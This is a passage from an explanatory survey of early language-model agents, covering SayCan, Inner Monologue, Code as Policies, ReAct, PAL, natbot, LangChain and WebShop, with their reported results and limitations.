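| Explicit wording (15) | "Move the rice chips to the far counter" | 93% / 87% | 93% / 47% | 93% |
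| Dependent on the robot's state (11) | "Put the coke on the counter", with the can perhaps already in hand | 64% / 55% | 64% / 55% | 18% |
| Crowdsourced (15) | "My favorite drink is redbull, bring one" | 87% / 87% | 73% / 60% | 67% |
| Long-horizon (15) | Bring an apple, a coke and a water bottle | 73% / 47% | 73% / 47% | 67% |
| All (101) | | 84% / 74% | 81% / 60% | 67% |

The language model's knowledge of how to tidy a kitchen transferred from the mock kitchen to the real one more easily than the robot's physical skills did. The success rate fell by three percentage points for planning and by 14 for execution. For explicitly worded instructions, where the difference was clearest, SayCan planned 93% correctly in both kitchens, but the robot completed 87% in the mock kitchen and only 47% in the real one.

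Affordances helped most where the right step depended on the situation, raising plan success from 18% to 64%. Across all instructions, they raised it from 67% to 84%. This cut failures by about half, although the paper's introduction describes it as nearly doubling performance. The gain was smaller against a stronger alternative, which planned 74% of the instructions correctly. In that method, PaLM wrote its steps freely and a program mapped them to the nearest skill, much as in the VirtualHome experiments. Without the language model, the robot's learned controller completed none of the instructions when the researchers gave them to it directly and in full.

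Ahn and colleagues also ran the whole system with FLAN in place of PaLM. Plan success fell to 70% and execution to 61%, and on long-horizon instructions execution fell from 47% to 33%. The robot's skills were the same, so PaLM's better results came from the language model alone. In a test of written plans without affordances, increasing PaLM's size beyond 62 billion parameters made little difference. It got 38% right with 8 billion parameters, 72% with 62 billion, and 74% with the full 540 billion.

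The researchers attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. Because 84% of the 101 plans were correct, these percentages cover only about 16 failures. They exclude cases in which the plan was correct but the robot failed to carry it out.

Stopping too early was the usual failure on long-horizon instructions. When asked for two objects, the system might deliver one and then choose "done". Even in a successful nine-step run, it nearly stopped at the fifth step. The formula doesn't track whether the whole instruction has been satisfied, so the decision to stop depends on how probable "done" is as the next item in the list.

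SayCan also struggled with negation. The word "apple" in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple" can make apples more probable, even though the request excludes them. To address this, the researchers had PaLM write a short explanation of the request before scoring began, a form of chain of thought. When someone asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the scores then followed the explanation. The researchers published several successful examples but no success rate.

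Drawer tasks were tested in a separate case study because the skill for opening drawers had been too unreliable for the main test. Adding them required new entries in the skill list, a few examples in the prompt, and a rule that every drawer action was possible when the robot stood next to the drawers. SayCan planned all 21 attempts correctly and completed 33%. Hiding a can of 7up in the drawer worked 83% of the time, but restocking both a coke and a pepsi never worked. Attempts usually failed because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

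A weakness of SayCan's design is that the wrapper adds each step to the list whether or not the step succeeded. If the robot opens a drawer only halfway, the wrapper still adds "open the drawer", and the language model continues as if the drawer were fully open.

### Telling the model what happened

Inner Monologue, published in July 2022 with Wenlong Huang again as first author, corrects that record by adding feedback to the prompt. Some of the feedback comes from success detection, which reports whether the last skill worked. Other feedback describes the objects in view or the parts of the task already complete. The model can also ask a person a question, such as which drink they would prefer, and the reply goes into the prompt.

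The model learns how to respond to these reports from examples in its prompt. In one, the robot tries to pick up a bottle of water, the text "success: no" follows, and the next step is to try again. In another, the robot goes to get a bottle of water, but the scene report lists only tea, grapefruit soda and chips, so the next step is to pick up the soda. ReAct later compared its own prompt with one in this style.

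The first experiments used a simulated table with coloured blocks and bowls, and the researchers added noise to make the robot arm miss. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT planned the moves. For the most detailed feedback, the model first wrote out its goals, such as "Brown block is on the top left corner", and after each move the simulator listed which goals were met. If the arm knocked a block out of place, the goal for that block disappeared from the list, and the model could plan to put it back.

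Compared with giving the planner only a list of the objects, this feedback raised the success rate for putting blocks into matching bowls from 56% to 82%, and for stacking all the blocks from 4% to 26%. But the rate for moving every block to one corner or side stayed at 30%, so feedback about what had gone wrong didn't always lead to a successful repair.

On a real table, the robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks or sort toy fruit from bottles, again with noise added to its movements. A planner that looked at the scene only once, at the start, left out objects that were hidden behind others and succeeded in 20% of runs. Success rose to 45% when the list of objects was updated after each move, to 40% when the planner received only a report of whether each move had worked, and to 90% with both. Each task had only ten runs, but the two kinds of report clearly solved different problems.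 The updated list showed objects the planner had missed, while the report on each move prompted it to repeat failed grasps.

The last experiment used SayCan's kitchen robot, with PaLM and the same affordances. Over 120 trials of eight instructions, SayCan alone succeeded 30.8% of the time. The success rate was 48.7% with success detection and 60.4% with object descriptions as well.

SayCan's figure is low because people deliberately interfered in some of the trials to make a skill fail. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks and none of the tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, because it had no explicit way to retry. Inner Monologue, with full feedback, completed 44.4% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the combined tasks. The gap was smaller in the undisturbed trials. For example, feedback raised success at picking up objects from 50% to 75%. SayCan also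 completed 83.3% of the undisturbed drawer tasks, compared with 33% in its own paper, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

In the kitchen, a person told the system what objects were in front of the camera. Huang and colleagues did this to see how much accurate descriptions could help. They separately tested two automatic detectors, the better of which missed 28% of the objects. The 48.7% is therefore the better guide to what the kitchen system could do without human help, because it relied on a trained network to detect success.

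The model did some things that the exemplars did not show. The researchers gave the robot a purple block too heavy to lift, and after a person told it so, the model proposed finding a lighter one. It also switched tasks when a person changed the request partway through, and chose "done" after someone said "please stop". These were individual demonstrations, and the researchers noted that the behaviour was inconsistent.

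Feedback also introduced errors. If the detector wrongly reported a failure, the robot repeated a finished step, and if it wrongly reported a success, the plan continued despite the failure. Even when the report was correct, the language model sometimes proposed an action on an object that wasn't there, because a description in the prompt makes the right action more probable but doesn't guarantee it.

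### Letting the model write the program

SayCan and Inner Monologue both choose from a list of skills. If someone says "move the coke can a bit to the right", the robot needs a skill for moving things a bit to the right, and adding one may require new data and training. To avoid this, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had Codex write a short Python program for each instruction. For the coke can, the program amounts to this:

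```
until the gripper is around the can:
    move the gripper toward the can
close the gripper
read the gripper's position (x, y, z)
move the gripper to (x, y + 0.1, z)
open the gripper
```

No one had defined a skill for this movement, and the model itself translated "a bit" into the number 0.1. The prompt lists the basic functions for finding objects and moving the robot, and gives example instructions with matching code. If the model's program calls a function that doesn't exist, the wrapper has the model write that function too. On 37 robot programming problems, this raised the largest Codex model's success rate from 81% to 95%.

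The program also handles much of the action loop. In Inner Monologue, each observation returns to the language model as text before the next action. Here the program reads the sensors and can repeat a movement until a condition holds. It may call the language model again, for instance to work out which object "the left most block" refers to, but it doesn't have to do so before every movement. The robot can therefore respond much faster to what its sensors detect. However, a mistake in the code keeps running until the program ends or someone stops it.

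Liang and colleagues measured success only in simulation, with 50 trials per task. On familiar multi-step tasks, such as putting blocks in matching bowls, the programs succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 86% for a language model that planned in ordinary sentences. When both the instructions and details such as the colours were new, the success rates fell to 80% and 64%. CLIPort, a robot controller trained on 30,000 demonstrations, scored 79% on the familiar tasks and 0% on the new ones.

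Other tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, needed exact positions, and planning in sentences could not handle them. On familiar versions of these tasks, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%. On new versions, CLIPort failed almost completely, while the programs succeeded 62% of the time. Code was therefore most useful where a task differed from anything in the training data or the prompt. The team also showed real robots drawing shapes, sorting objects on a table and working in a kitchen, but gave no success rates.

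The programs could use only what the basic functions provided. No available vision model could describe a path as "bumpy", so the system could not interpret an instruction to make a movement less bumpy. Instructions much more complex than the examples also failed. The researchers expected "build a house with the blocks" to be too hard, because no example showed how to build anything in three dimensions. The system also could not tell beforehand whether an instruction was possible or whether its program would work.

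The 2026 survey *Code as Agent Harness* credits Liang and colleagues with clearly formulating the idea of code as the interface between a model and its environment, and lists several later robot systems built on it. Another 2026 survey, *Beyond NL2Code*, still identifies physical grounding as the main bottleneck, because code consists of discrete symbols while a robot's movement is continuous, partly random, and limited by its body and by contact with other objects.

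A robot is also harder to check in advance when a language model writes its programs. Engineers can test every skill on SayCan's list before the model selects one, but they can't test every program a model might write. Liang and colleagues' wrapper rejected programs that tried to import other software or run further text as code, which protects the computer more than the people near the robot. In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Liang and Zeng (2022) warned that the robot might do something unintended unless someone checked each program before it ran. They proposed limiting the basic movements available to the model, but acknowledged that movements that are safe separately may be unsafe in a new combination.

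## Can a prompt alone make a language model act?

WebGPT and SayCan's robots both learned from thousands of human demonstrations. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues instead put one to six worked examples in PaLM's prompt, left its weights unchanged, and connected it to Wikipedia, a text-based household game and a simulated web shop. They called the method ReAct, for reasoning and acting, because the model writes out its reasoning between its actions.

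### How a thought differs from an action

ReAct combines reasoning and acting, which earlier work had handled separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasons in writing before it answers, but it can draw only on its training, so one invented fact can lead to errors in every later step. Systems like WebGPT could look facts up, but their models wrote commands without any reasoning in between.

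Yao and colleagues joined the two by enlarging the action space. If A is the set of commands the wrapper can carry out, and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, the new action space is

Â = A ∪ L

At each step, the policy π(â_t | c_t) selects an item â_t from this larger set. The context then grows in one of two ways:

- thought (â_t in L): c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)
- action (â_t in A): c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t, o_{t+1})

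When the model writes a thought, the wrapper only adds it to the context. When the model writes an action, the wrapper carries it out, which may change the environment, and also adds the resulting observation o_{t+1} to the context.

A thought can change what the model does next, even though it adds no new information about the world, because the model predicts each command from everything in its context. The model can write down one inference at a time and continue from there, whereas without thoughts it may have to draw several inferences from a long record while predicting a single command. In a long task, the thoughts also record which parts are finished.

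Because L is unlimited, a system that learned only by trial and error would be unlikely to find useful thoughts. A large language model has a great advantage because it has already learned from text what people tend to write when they work through a problem. To make the exemplars, people solved a few tasks and typed their thoughts alongside their commands. For factual questions, they wrote a thought before every action. For the games, which can take dozens of actions, they wrote only a few thoughts, and the model determined when to add its own.

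### One question in ReAct's format

For factual questions, the model had three commands:

| Command | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|
| search[entity] | Returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title, or five similar titles if there is no such page |
| lookup[string] | Returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser |
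| finish[answer] | Ends the task with that answer |

Better search tools were available. Yao and colleagues chose weak ones to imitate a person using Wikipedia, and to force the model to find its way by reasoning. The following trajectory is an invented example with simplified observations:

```
Question:      Which opened first, the Eiffel Tower or the bridge
               that John Roebling designed for the East River?

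Thought 1:     I need to identify Roebling's bridge, find out when
               it opened, and compare that with the Eiffel Tower.
Action 1:      search[Roebling East River bridge]
Observation 1: Could not find [Roebling East River bridge].
               Similar: [Brooklyn Bridge, Manhattan Bridge,
               East River, Queensboro Bridge, Hell Gate Bridge]

Thought 2:     Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, so I need
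               its opening date.
Action 2:      search[Brooklyn Bridge]
Observation 2: The Brooklyn Bridge is a suspension bridge in New
               York City. It links Manhattan and Brooklyn ...

Thought 3:     This does not give the date. I can look up "opened".
Action 3:      lookup[opened]
Observation 3: (Result 1 / 6) The bridge opened on May 24, 1883.

Thought 4:     The bridge opened in 1883. I need to search the
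               Eiffel Tower next.
Action 4:      search[Eiffel Tower]
Observation 4: The Eiffel Tower is an iron tower in Paris. Gustave
               Eiffel's company built it from 1887 to 1889 ...

Thought 5:     Work on the tower began in 1887, after the bridge
               had opened, so the answer is the Brooklyn Bridge.
Action 5:      finish[Brooklyn Bridge]
```

The wrapper supplies the observations, and the model writes the thoughts and actions. In Thought 2, the model must rely on what it learned in training, because nothing in the first observation connects Roebling with any of the five titles. If it remembered wrongly, it would read the wrong page. By Thought 5, both dates are in the context, and the model compares them in writing before answering. Yao and colleagues found that thoughts were especially useful at this last stage, where a model that only acted could collect the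 right facts and still answer wrongly.

### Results on factual questions

Yao and colleagues used two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts only if it matches the stored answer exactly. Fever consists of claims, which the model must label as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia. The researchers wrote six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for Fever, then removed parts of them to make the prompts for the simpler methods. All the prompted methods in the table used PaLM with 540 billion parameters:

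| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Most common answer from 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with chains of thought as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Chains of thought, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best supervised system | 67.5% | 89.5% |

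On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than the same model answering directly, without access to Wikipedia. It did better on Fever, where true and false claims may differ only in a small detail and a vague memory of the subject is not enough. Adding thoughts to actions raised the score by about two points on both datasets. All the prompted methods scored far below systems trained specifically for these questions.

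To find out why ReAct had not done better on HotpotQA, the researchers read 200 trajectories, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of ReAct and chain of thought. They sorted the failures by hand:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that did not match the stored one | 29% | 28% |

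Access to Wikipedia nearly eliminated invented facts, but the model made other errors instead. A frequent reasoning error in ReAct was that the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the program always took the most probable next token. An unhelpful search result could also derail the model, which then had trouble finding a new approach.

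ReAct's correct answers were somewhat more trustworthy. Of the 50 the researchers checked, 94% rested on sound facts and reasoning, compared with 86% for chain of thought. Exact matching also marked many correct answers wrong, as the last row of the table shows. If the samples are representative, this happened on about a fifth of all the questions for each method.

Since the two methods failed in different ways, the researchers combined them. In one version, the wrapper switched to chains of thought if ReAct had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever. In the other, it switched to ReAct if fewer than half of the chains of thought agreed on an answer. Yao and colleagues described this as letting the model decide when to switch, though the wrapper followed a fixed rule. The combinations gave the best prompted results on both datasets. With only three to five chains of thought,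 they matched the results of using 21 chains of thought alone.

Prompting was much less successful with smaller models. With the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct scored lower on HotpotQA than answering directly, chain of thought or acting without thoughts. The researchers concluded that these models had trouble learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

Fine-tuning reversed the order, making ReAct the best of the four methods. Yao and colleagues trained the smaller models on 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer, much as Parisi and colleagues had trained TALM on its own successful tool calls. The 8-billion-parameter model then did better than any prompted 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model did better than any prompted 540-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on answers or chains of thought helped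 much less. Yao and colleagues argue that it mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, while training on trajectories teaches it how to look them up, which also helps with new questions.

### Results in the household game and the web shop

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The player receives a goal, such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp, and types commands like "go to coffeetable 1" or "take paper 2". A house can have more than 50 places to look, and even a player that knows the solution may need more than 50 steps. Common knowledge about where objects are likely to be, such as a desk lamp on a desk, helps the player search.

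For each of the six types of task, Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games and made six prompts by choosing two of the games in every possible order. They tested each prompt on 134 new games, with and without the thoughts. They also compared ReAct with BUTLER, an earlier system that learned by imitating about 100,000 expert games for each type of task.

| Method | Games won |
|---|---|
| ReAct, best of six prompts | 71% |
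| ReAct, average of six prompts | 57% |
| ReAct, worst of six prompts | 48% |
| Actions without thoughts, best of six prompts | 45% |
| BUTLER, best of eight runs | 37% |

The improvement of 34 percentage points over earlier methods in the paper's summary is the difference between ReAct's best prompt and BUTLER's best run. Someone who wrote a single prompt could not count on having the best one. ReAct's average was 20 points above BUTLER's best run, which is still a large gain from a handful of examples. A more telling result is that even ReAct's worst prompt won more games than either alternative at its best.

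In a footnote, Yao and colleagues mention that other researchers had achieved much better results than BUTLER's by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 3,553 games. They left that model out of the comparison because it had been trained on all six types of task together.

The benefit of thoughts also looks smaller in the results for each type of task. Across the six types, the best figures average 75% for ReAct and 64% for acting without thoughts, a difference of 11 points rather than 26. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the table probably takes the best prompt for each type separately. If so, prompts without thoughts could do fairly well on one type of task and badly on another, and thoughts made the results depend less on the choice of examples.

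Without thoughts, the model often failed to break a goal into parts or lost track of where things were. In one game it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one, although this was clear from the record of the game. With thoughts, it could note that it still had to find the shaker and list other likely places to look.

The researchers also tested which thoughts mattered. They rewrote the exemplars in the style of Inner Monologue, so that the thoughts described only the current goal and the part of it still to be done. They removed thoughts about whether a part was finished, what to do next and where an object was likely to be. The best prompt of this kind won 53% of the games and the average was 48%, compared with 71% and 57% for ReAct. The model often misjudged whether it had finished a step, or didn't know where to search. Because the test covered only a prompting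 style in a text game, it provides little evidence about Inner Monologue's own robots, which relied on detectors to report whether a grasp had worked. A 2024 re-examination of ReAct questioned whether the improvement came from the reasoning in the thoughts.

In WebShop, an online shop with 1.18 million real products, the model had to find and buy a product that met a description, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. A purchase counted as a success only if the product met every requirement. In 500 tests with one worked example in the prompt, acting without thoughts succeeded 30.1% of the time, about the same as the 28.7% for a model trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning. ReAct, which added thoughts, succeeded 40.0% of the time. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time. They looked at more products and reworded their searches more often,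 which remained difficult for the prompted model.

Prompting also worked with GPT-3. A version fine-tuned to follow instructions won 78.4% of the ALFWorld games with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. It also scored slightly higher than PaLM on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, 30.8% to 29.4%.

People can also correct the model by editing its written thoughts. In one ALFWorld game that ReAct had lost, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task. Correcting its actions directly would have required typing dozens of commands. Yao and colleagues left a systematic study of this kind of editing for later work.

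### Programs that calculated or searched for the model

Several other wrappers of 2022 relied on the same observation, that a language model can write an instruction for an ordinary program. The earliest of those described here was MRKL, pronounced "miracle", from the company AI21 Labs. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), released in May, describes a neural network called a router that reads each input and sends it to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or another language model. If no special module fits, the input goes to a general language model.

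The router also has to turn a sentence like "I had twelve balls and lost one" into numbers and an operation that a calculator can use. The researchers first tried this with a few examples in the prompt. The model often extracted the right sum, but not reliably enough for a commercial product. They then used prompt tuning, which trains a short string of artificial tokens (ten in this case) to place before the input and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. They trained on arithmetic questions that a program had generated from templates.

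After training only on one-digit additions, the system correctly answered every test addition, with numbers of up to nine digits. The model only had to copy the numbers, and the calculator added them. Without a calculator, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones.

The model made the remaining errors. After training on numbers written as digits, it passed the right arithmetic problem to the calculator only 16% of the time when a question spelled its numbers out as words. When trained on words, it handled digits almost perfectly. Karpas and colleagues concluded that there was no free lunch, but that lunch was "in many cases affordable". In their system, a prompt written by hand could get a model to use a tool, but the model needed training to do so reliably.

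In November 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave the model a larger share of the work. PAL stands for program-aided language models. The model reads a word problem and writes a short Python program, and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer. One exemplar asks how much money Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each. In shortened form, the program is:

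```
cash = 23
spent_on_bagels = 5 * 3
answer = cash - spent_on_bagels
```

The examples in the prompt never include the final answer, so the model learns to stop once the program is complete. PAL with Codex solved 72.0% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, compared with 65.6% for Codex using chain of thought.

PAL's advantage over chain of thought was much larger with big numbers. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. PAL still solved about 61% of the problems, while chain of thought fell below 25%. The researchers compared chain-of-thought answers to 25 problems before and after the change, and the reasoning was almost the same in 16 of them. Most of these failures were therefore mistakes in arithmetic, which the interpreter does in PAL.

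The interpreter can't correct a bad program, and some of the work still depends on the model's general knowledge. When a question lists furniture and food and asks for the number of vegetables, the model identifies the vegetables and Python adds up the quantities. On counting questions like this, PAL scored 96.7% and chain of thought 73.0%. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes a similar method from the same period, Program of Thoughts, and notes that the model's only remaining task is to divide the problem into executable steps.

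PAL ran each program once, at the end, and the model never saw the result. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a wrapper could run the code piece by piece and return each result to the model. This would have created an action loop, but they kept the simpler method.

Self-Ask, a prompting method also from 2022, does return results to the model. The examples in its prompt show the model how to break a question into follow-up questions. When the model writes one, the wrapper sends it to a search engine and inserts the result as an "intermediate answer". Given a 2022 question about the home town of the reigning men's U.S. Open tennis champion, the model first writes a follow-up question about who the champion is, and the search returns Carlos Alcaraz. It then writes one about where Alcaraz comes from, receives El Palmar in Spain, and gives that as the final answer. Because there is only one tool,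 the model doesn't need a separate command to call it, and the follow-up question fills the roles that ReAct gives to a thought and an action.

### natbot and LangChain

Individual programmers were also connecting GPT-3 to ordinary software. In June 2021, six months before WebGPT, Sharif Shameem gave GPT-3 access to the Chrome browser with the objective "please buy me Airpods". He reported on Twitter that the model found the product page but then got sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy (sharifshameem, 2021). He had done no fine-tuning and used only a few examples in the prompt. Because a web page was too long for one prompt, his program split it into pieces, had the model suggest an action for each, and then prompted it to choose the best suggestion.

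Shameem's experiment and Adept's work inspired natbot, by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Posting as natfriedman (2022) on 29 September, he showed GPT-3 controlling a browser and called the result "pretty neat! But also quite flakey". He promised to publish the code shortly, and the software index Ecosyste.ms dates the natbot repository to four minutes later. The index lists the project's size as less than seven kilobytes.

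The wrapper opens a real browser and reduces the page to a short text with numbered links, buttons and input boxes. It adds this text to the prompt, along with the objective, the page's address and the previous command. The model then writes one command, which can be to scroll, click a numbered item, or type text into a box, with or without submitting the form. The prompt explains the commands and gives three examples, each pairing a page with the right command. In one, the page is Google's home page, the objective is to book a table for four at a restaurant called Dorsia, and the right command is to search Google for the restaurant on the booking site OpenTable.

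natbot had less memory than WebGPT, since the model saw only its last command and no notes from earlier pages. It also wrote no thoughts. Yet it could do something WebGPT could not, which was to fill in forms on the live web. Yao and colleagues had deliberately limited ReAct to Wikipedia and a simulated shop, where the model could not buy anything.

Friedman said the hardest part was turning a web page into text that fitted into a single prompt. He had hired a freelance programmer to help with this and had hardly worked on the prompt. The programmer and blogger Willison (2022), in *30th September 2022*, called natbot an "extremely devious hack" and thought the prompt was worth reading. Nobody published a success rate. One person reported that Walmart's website had blocked the program as a bot within about five seconds. The project's page, *natbot*, includes requests for a better prompt, a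 better way of converting pages to text, and a recorder for collecting human feedback.

By the end of October, programmers could get several of these wrappers in one package, LangChain, which Harrison Chase began as a side project of roughly 800 lines. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) said he had met people at meetups who were experimenting with language models, noticed a few patterns in what they built, and put those patterns into code. LangChain's introductory page, *Building applications with LLMs through composability* (2022), also credits projects its developers had seen on Twitter. Its first examples recreated both Self-Ask with a search engine and a tool for mathematical questions.

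In these examples, the library rather than the model set the order of the steps. A "chain" was a fixed series of steps, such as retrieving a document and then having the model write an answer from it. The model wrote the text, and the library filled in the prompts, called the other programs and passed their results along.

LangChain's first version dates from 24 October 2022. A ReAct chain appears in its change log two days later, in the same month as Yao and colleagues' paper, and the package of 27 October also includes natbot. LangChain's *Philosophy*, a page on the project's aims and history, dates the addition of general-purpose agents to December. These were based on ReAct, and the model wrote its choice of tool in a structured format that the library could read and carry out. According to the same page, a prototype of such an agent is easy to build, but it is "still really hard" to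 make one reliable enough for regular use.

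## What did training on computer actions add?

Prompting relies on what a language model has already learned from text, and text rarely records mouse movements. The alternative is to record people using software and train a model on their clicks and keystrokes, as OpenAI had done with WebGPT's text-only browser. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and Princeton measured how well this worked on more ordinary web pages. The start-up Adept also demonstrated a model that used commercial websites, but published no measurements.

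### 2.4 million demonstrations

Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to operate the Chrome browser with a mouse and keyboard (*A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, 2022). They used MiniWoB++, a set of 104 small browser tasks ranging from clicking a button to booking a flight. Each task comes with a written instruction, and a program scores the result.

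At each step, the network receives the instruction, a small image of the screen and the DOM, which is the browser's structured list of the text, buttons and boxes on the page. It then picks one of ten kinds of action, of which seven use the mouse, two use the keyboard and one does nothing. To move the mouse, it also picks a position on a 51 by 51 grid. The environment supplies the pieces of text a task requires, so the network can choose one to enter instead of composing it.

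This network had a vocabulary of 370 words and no earlier training on ordinary text, so it was not a language model in the sense used so far. Anything it learned about forms and flights came from demonstrations and practice. Seventy-seven people spent about 6,300 hours producing 2.4 million demonstrations. The researchers discarded the roughly 5% that had failed, then trained the network by behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning at the same time, with equal weight, whereas WebGPT's builders had used one after the other.

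Averaged over all the tasks, the network scored as well as the people did. Cloning alone did much worse, as these examples show (1.00 is a perfect average score):

| Task | People | Cloning and RL | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Copy and paste | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Click on moving items | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

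Humphreys and colleagues don't explain why cloning failed so badly on the longer forms. One likely reason is that every field has to be right, and a network that only copies people has few examples of what to do after a mistake that people rarely made. With reinforcement learning alone, a network that clicks at random will almost never complete the flight task, which has more than 1.9 billion possible versions, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The demonstrations help it succeed often enough to learn from the rewards.

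The 2017 paper that introduced the original MiniWoB had already proposed combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning, but it used only 17 hours of recordings, and cloning solved just 5% more tasks than random behaviour. Later teams turned to special commands that act directly on page elements, or to carefully ordered training tasks. Humphreys and colleagues, who had about 400 times as much data as the 2017 paper, concluded that earlier work had mainly lacked data. When they cut their dataset to a thousandth, or about six hours, the demonstrations gave no significant advantage over reinforcement learning alone. Performance was still rising when they used the full set.

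Training one network on all 104 tasks also took less practice per task than training a separate network for each, which suggests that some skills carried over between tasks. But the researchers tested the network on new versions of the tasks it had practised, and they report no test on an unfamiliar kind of task.

The average also hides some large differences. People did badly at clicking moving items, probably because of network delays, which makes the human average easier to match. The neural network failed completely on two tasks. In one, it had to repeat a sequence of button presses, but it observed the screen only about twice a second and often missed a press. In the other, it had to find and delete a file with Unix commands, and the researchers could not explain why it failed. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, so small differences between conditions mean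 little.

Performance fell by 75% without the DOM. Removing the screen image did much less harm, because the DOM in MiniWoB++ describes even drawn shapes. Much other software has no such description, so the network would have to rely on the image there. When the researchers instead removed the ready-made pieces of text, the network still completed forms, because it had learned from the recordings to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the right box.

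Most MiniWoB++ instructions come from templates, and the scoring program determines exactly what counts as success. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledged that this left out the problem of working out what a person wants.

### A shop with a million products

WebShop, the simulated shop later used to test ReAct, has instructions that people wrote in their own words. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued in *WebShop* that MiniWoB++ required too few decisions across several pages, and that raw mouse clicks and keystrokes made larger tasks impractical. Their shop therefore allows only two kinds of action, searching for text and choosing a button or link. At DeepMind, Humphreys and colleagues made the opposite choice. They wanted a mouse and keyboard because these work in any program and because people use them too, which makes recordings of people easy to imitate.

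The 12,087 instructions came from crowdworkers, each of whom saw a product from Amazon and described it as if to a shopping assistant. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles that are good in the rain and cost less than $90. The buyer sees only the instruction and the shop's pages, while the environment keeps a hidden list of each product's attributes for scoring. The reward for a purchase is

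r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, so that butter doesn't score well on a request for plant-based meat just because both are free of genetically modified ingredients. The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price. Shoes that match everything except the colour get a reward of 3/4, but only a reward of 1 counts as a success.

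To shop, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two language models that were much smaller than GPT-3. BART learned to write search queries from 1,421 human examples. BERT learned to choose among the buttons on a page from 9,558 recorded choices. For reinforcement learning, the researchers left BART unchanged, because earlier work had found that such training could damage a model's language, and adjusted BERT with this loss:

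loss = −(R − V) × log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of choosing action a on page o, R is the reward that followed, and V is the reward the model had predicted from that page. Training makes the action more probable if R is higher than V and less probable if R is lower. One further term trains V, and another keeps the model from settling on a few actions too early.

A simple program that searched for the whole instruction and bought the first result succeeded 9.6% of the time. The cloned agent succeeded 29.1% of the time, less than half as often as human experts. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average reward from 0.599 to 0.624 but slightly lowered its success rate, to 28.7%.

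The agent's average session fell from about nine steps to fewer than five, and it compared fewer products. It got better at matching attributes, product type and price, but worse at selecting options such as size. Partial credit in the reward may partly explain this haste, since a quick purchase that is mostly right can earn most of the reward. Asked for a pair of white blackout shades 66 inches wide and high, the agent searched once, with one measurement wrong, then opened a product and bought it without choosing a size. A person given the same request looked at one product, shortened the query to "66 x 66 blackout shades", and found an exact match.

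To separate searching from choosing, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that had access to the hidden scores and tried every product and option in the search results. With the instruction itself as the query, it succeeded 85.4% of the time. The search results therefore usually contained the right product, and the agents' main weakness was in choosing it. However, the program needed hundreds or thousands of steps for each purchase, so its success rate doesn't measure what a practical shopper could do.

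Pretraining on text still mattered. Replacing BERT's pretrained weights with random ones before cloning cut the success rate by nearly two-thirds. With the pretrained weights but no cloning, reinforcement learning did worse than the simple rule. So the roughly one thousand recorded sessions in WebShop were useful largely because the models could already process language. ReAct later reached a 40% success rate in WebShop with a prompt alone, but it used PaLM, a far larger model, so the comparison doesn't settle whether prompting or training is better.

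### From the simulated shop to Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues then tested their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites using 100 of the test instructions, with no further training and only two small additions to the code. They scored the results by hand. The table gives success rates, including those of people, who were selected experts in WebShop and crowdworkers on the real sites.

| | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
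|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Cloning | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Cloning, then RL | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 59.6% | 65% | 40% |

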